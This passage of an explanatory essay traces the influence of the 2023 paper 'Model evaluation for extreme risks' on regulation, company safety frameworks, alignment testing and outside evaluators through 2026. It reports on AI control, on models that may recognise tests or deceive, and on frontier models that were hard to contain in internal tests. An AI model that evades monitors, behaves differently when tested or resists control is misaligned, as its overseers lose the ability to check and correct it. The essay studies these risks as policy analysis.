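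"Model evaluation for extreme risks" also did not go as far as Altman, who proposed a licensing agency. It says only that an auditor or regulator might one day have to approve risky training runs, but it does recommend compulsory audits. A government could therefore cite it in support of either licences or audits alone.

Supporters of a pause could also find some support in the paper. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" tells developers to delay or stop training if evaluation results are bad enough, which is much closer to Altman's idea of stopping in response to evidence than to a fixed six-month pause for everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan could welcome its call to give outside researchers access to models, though it does nothing to increase the number of companies that build them. Its recommendations to developers apply only at the frontier, so they don't burden small companies working with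 older models, but they don't help newcomers catch up either.

The critics concerned with present harms could use very little of "Model evaluation for extreme risks". Shevlane and his co-authors expressly left out the risks of a model doing an important job badly, which they thought existing tests of accuracy and reliability could mostly cover. They also left out risks that depend mainly on wider social and economic forces. A faulty benefits system or the loss of thousands of jobs would therefore fall outside the paper's scope, however much harm it did.

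### What governments did

In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, had promised to have their models tested internally and externally before release. In October President Biden ordered developers to report any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, along with the results of their safety tests. Sunak hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park in early November. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the same time, and the governments at the summit backed a scientific report chaired by Bengio, according to the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

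The European Union went furthest in writing evaluation into law. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce any serious risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Altman had called this measure the easiest but preferred another. Neither the Act nor a California law in force since January 2026 requires a licence. The California law makes large developers publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state.

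The US federal government has since come closer to licensing without passing a licensing law. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Also in June, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October 2026 Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system. Altman had asked in 2023 for an agency with stated tests that a model must pass, but in early November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework.

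## How the paper was judged, and how the judgments have held up

Much of the press coverage in May 2023 simply described *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The news site Tech Monitor retold DeepMind's announcement and added a comment from Harry Borovick, a lawyer at the legal AI company Luminance, who wanted clearer and more consistent rules.

In *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023), Fortune's AI editor Jeremy Kahn found the paper's details less interesting than the fact that rival laboratories were still talking to each other. OpenAI had refused to publish even basic information about GPT-4, largely for competitive reasons, and Google had said it would be less open too. Kahn wondered how long the cooperation could last without a government to organise it. He also saw antitrust law as an obstacle, since it restricts what competitors may agree among themselves.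 Google's Kent Walker had just asked for legal protection for companies that discuss safety, and Kahn thought that was probably sensible.

Antitrust law did not prevent further cooperation. In July 2023 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for work on safety. Some readers had not noticed that a coalition was behind the paper. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* called it "a new paper from Google DeepMind".

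The Decoder, an AI news site, observed that the proposals largely matched what the industry was already asking for, such as Altman's requests to the Senate. The paper was therefore a poor test of whether the companies would accept rules they disliked, though the match does not make the proposals wrong.

Toner, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave a more measured judgment in *Skating to Where the Puck is Going*, an October 2023 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It summarised a discussion that CSET and Google DeepMind had hosted in July. They considered capability tests "a productive first step", but not a comprehensive way to manage risk. At best, a test could give early warning of some dangers, and that warning might trigger compulsory reporting and extra safeguards. Several participants thought that industry carried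 too much of the responsibility, and the report called for governments to have enough expertise to describe and run tests themselves.

DeepMind co-hosted the discussion, and Jess Whittlestone co-wrote both the evaluation paper and the report, so the report's judgment was not fully independent. CSET noted that the conclusions did not necessarily reflect its own views or DeepMind's.

### The argument on LessWrong

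The sharpest exchange was among people who already worried about AI catastrophe. On 25 May, Stein-Perlman (2023) shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in the post *DeepMind*. On LessWrong, another discussion site, he called it "the first great public writeup on model evals [evaluations] for averting existential catastrophe". He thought that if humanity survived AI, good tests that everyone used would probably be a big part of the reason. One reader, Michael Wiebe, complained that "evals" was jargon that excludes outsiders.

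A commenter who writes as jbash replied with a long attack on what they called "a terrifying paper". As jbash saw it, the companies planned to build things they knew might be extremely dangerous and check afterwards. The attack rested on three main claims:

- Companies cannot separate dangerous abilities from the ones they want to sell. A good programming assistant joined to a system that can pursue goals is most of the way to an automated hacker, and customers can connect the two themselves.
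- Companies lack the discipline to withhold a very capable model once they have invested heavily in it. "Non-deployment is not going to happen," jbash wrote.
- Testers learn how a model responds to the attacks they think of, but users will do things nobody thought of. A company that passes its own tests may wrongly conclude that it has done enough.

jbash thought that the best hope of keeping the laboratories from releasing something really dangerous was a total shutdown, which outsiders would have to impose. Even that might achieve little, because other people would carry on.

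One reader replied that the argument proved too much, because governments could prevent dangerous training runs if they monitored training and enforced sufficiently strong capability tests. This answers the point about discipline, since companies would no longer make the decision, but it requires tests strong enough to rely on, and jbash doubted anyone could build them.

Another reader disagreed with almost everything. OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 to improve its alignment, and Anthropic had delayed Claude to avoid spurring OpenAI on, according to Anthropic employees the reader had spoken to. Someone at ARC Evals had also told this reader that both companies were willing to stop a release if necessary. ARC was trying to leave a margin for what users might get models to do, by giving the models extra tools and training them to be better at dangerous tasks.

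jbash conceded that the delays were "undeniably something", but pointed out that none had been really long and that commercial pressure would only grow. Anthropic's discipline would probably fail last, jbash guessed, so the company might be the first to fail commercially. That guess has aged badly. In November 2026 Anthropic's shares went on sale in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever.

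Readers also disagreed over the wording of the paper's recommendation that developers delay or pause training after worrying results. One commenter wanted it to say "cancel", since nobody knew how to align an AI much smarter than people. Another took "pause" to mean stopping until it was safe to continue. The first commenter accepted that the paper also suggests training a smaller model, but still thought the wording implied a short wait. Without real progress on alignment, there was little reason to expect better results a few months later.

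### Whether bad results stop a release

Companies soon set out what they would do if evaluations found dangerous abilities. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind the following May. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains how such frameworks usually work. The company names abilities it is not yet ready to handle safely, and commits to stronger security or other safeguards if a model reaches them. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company may need strong assurance that the model will refuse.

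Under its first framework, OpenAI would test a model at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled. It would score the model from low to critical on hacking, persuasion, acting autonomously, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI would not release a model that still scored "high" after safeguards were added, and would stop developing one that still scored "critical" until safeguards brought the score down. These specific rules were an advance on the 2023 paper, which never defined a "sufficiently concerning" result.

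But a company can rewrite its own rules. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the categories it tracked, and said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. jbash had this kind of commercial pressure in mind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons. A company may have good reasons to change a threshold, especially as it learns more, but a threshold is less binding if the company can change it.

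Test results can also have little effect because they come too late, as happened with Google DeepMind's early tests. In March 2024 its researchers, including Mary Phuong and Shevlane, published tests of the Gemini 1.0 models for persuasion and deception, hacking, self-proliferation and reasoning about themselves. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs. They also hired eight professional-level forecasters to predict, among other things, when future models would reach certain thresholds. They ran the tests in January 2024, after DeepMind had released the first Gemini models in December 2023, so the results could not inform that release, whatever other checks DeepMind had made beforehand.

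Early results were also hard to act on. In the July talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong (2024) described an OpenAI study in which two groups planned a biological attack and only one had a language model. The group with the model did slightly better. Such a small difference gives a company a reason to keep testing, but it is hardly enough to decide whether to release the model.

By 2026 the disputes were about whether a model had already crossed a written threshold. One reviewer was METR, the independent organisation that ARC Evals became. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, in a revised filing for its share sale, Anthropic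 said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

The best evidence against jbash's prediction also came that month. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. The companies have spent a great deal of money on these very capable models and have not released them. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

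The claim that non-deployment would never happen looks wrong, at least for now, but the weaker claim that companies would not hold out for long remains open. jbash's view that restraint would have to come from outside also has some support, since Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 only after the US government ordered it to.

A company can also make heavy use of a model without selling it. Anthropic's most capable model in July 2026 was for internal use only, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to the company's *Risk Report*. Some staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future models internal, though Anthropic told Axios that doing so does not make a model safe.

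Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher whom Shevlane and his co-authors thank in the paper, argued in an interview recorded in December 2025 that people now put too much emphasis on testing before release. One reason to take that view seriously is that engineers may have been using a model internally to write code for months, in which case a test just before release comes after much of the exposure. The 2023 paper called for tests during training and suggested that internal use might need them too, so this criticism applies more to how people have applied the paper than to what it proposed.

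### Whether alignment tests can give assurance

The part of the paper on alignment evaluations has held up less well. jbash called it "a huge handwave". Stein-Perlman later concluded that the paper had aged well with one big exception: alignment evaluations "can't really provide much evidence against catastrophic misalignment". Until better methods appear, he would assume that a model with dangerous abilities is misaligned and rely on control. Control means safeguards, such as monitoring and restricted permissions, that are supposed to work even if the model tries to get round them.

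The early company frameworks did not solve this problem. Companies could rely on capability tests while models were too weak to do catastrophic harm on their own, but they acknowledged in the frameworks that nobody yet knew what measurements would show that a model was safe once it might be able to seize power.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* shows how a developer now argues the point. Anthropic concludes that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment in its models is "very unlikely". It bases this on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong, an examination of how it trained these models, and an alignment assessment. Anthropic then argues that, even if it is mistaken, its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also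 includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, and its review would be worth little if it were misaligned.

This case draws on alignment evaluations, as the 2023 paper wanted, and on control, as Stein-Perlman preferred, so it has more layers than one based only on passing a test. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, were still not persuaded by most of it. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

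If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the case that models are safe depends mostly on capability tests, which are becoming less able to support it. A month later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A developer that relies on its models being too weak to cause a disaster needs to know when they no longer are.

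Stein-Perlman's doubt has therefore held up well. Developers still have reason to run alignment tests, because a test that catches a model deceiving its users gives them something to fix, but they should not rely on a clean result.

### What outsiders get to see

Google DeepMind's 2023 blueprint called for developers to give outside safety researchers and auditors access to their models. Three years later, that access could still be quite limited. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, relying mostly on information from Anthropic. METR had ten business days to test the model directly, and Anthropic could edit the summary.

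In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Gyges (2026) asked *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answered "No". METR had acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also had too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it.

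Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up any veto over their reports but can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

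The first big result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Readers could check little of this for themselves, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said that the details could help other developers go faster. METR's three pieces of work that autumn differed a good deal:

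| METR's work | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of testing | Edit it |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report alone | Veto or redact it; Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Research acceleration, November | Extensive internal data and a private version of the risk report | Redact anything non-public; Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

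METR saw the most evidence in November, but that was also when the public saw the smallest share of what had persuaded METR. This trade-off is natural, because a company has less to redact from a report based on documents it wrote itself. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second outside opinion would be especially helpful with evidence of that kind.

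OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

Outsiders now have far more access than ARC Evals had to GPT-4, so the hopes for this in the 2023 paper have partly come true. METR has criticised Anthropic in public, which counts against the suspicion that METR's social ties would keep it quiet. Gyges's point about authority still stands, because an evaluator who finds a serious problem can publish a warning but cannot stop a release. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face hosts open AI models and is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation.

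### What the paper itself changed

Similar ideas were already circulating when the paper appeared, so it may not be responsible for all of this. Citations are a better guide to its influence. Google's December 2023 technical report on Gemini cites the paper where it mentions testing for dangerous capabilities, including biological hazards, persuasion and hacking. DeepMind's 2024 study also cites it, as does *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues. The paper did influence these three documents, though they all came from the lead author's employer or from people who had helped write the paper.

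The paper's link to other companies is weaker. When Anthropic announced its first safety framework in September 2023, it thanked ARC Evals and said that work on scaling policies by ARC, Christiano's research centre, had inspired its approach. This is evidence of ARC's influence, but not of the paper's. The risks in OpenAI's first framework overlap heavily with the paper's list, but OpenAI had already tested GPT-4 for hacking and for help in obtaining chemicals before the paper came out.

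Toner and colleagues list much the same dangerous abilities as the paper, including self-copying and situational awareness. Whittlestone was among the authors and DeepMind was co-host, so the paper's ideas could easily have reached their report, but the similar lists don't prove that they did. Amodei cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks as a precedent for the embedded evaluators of 2026.
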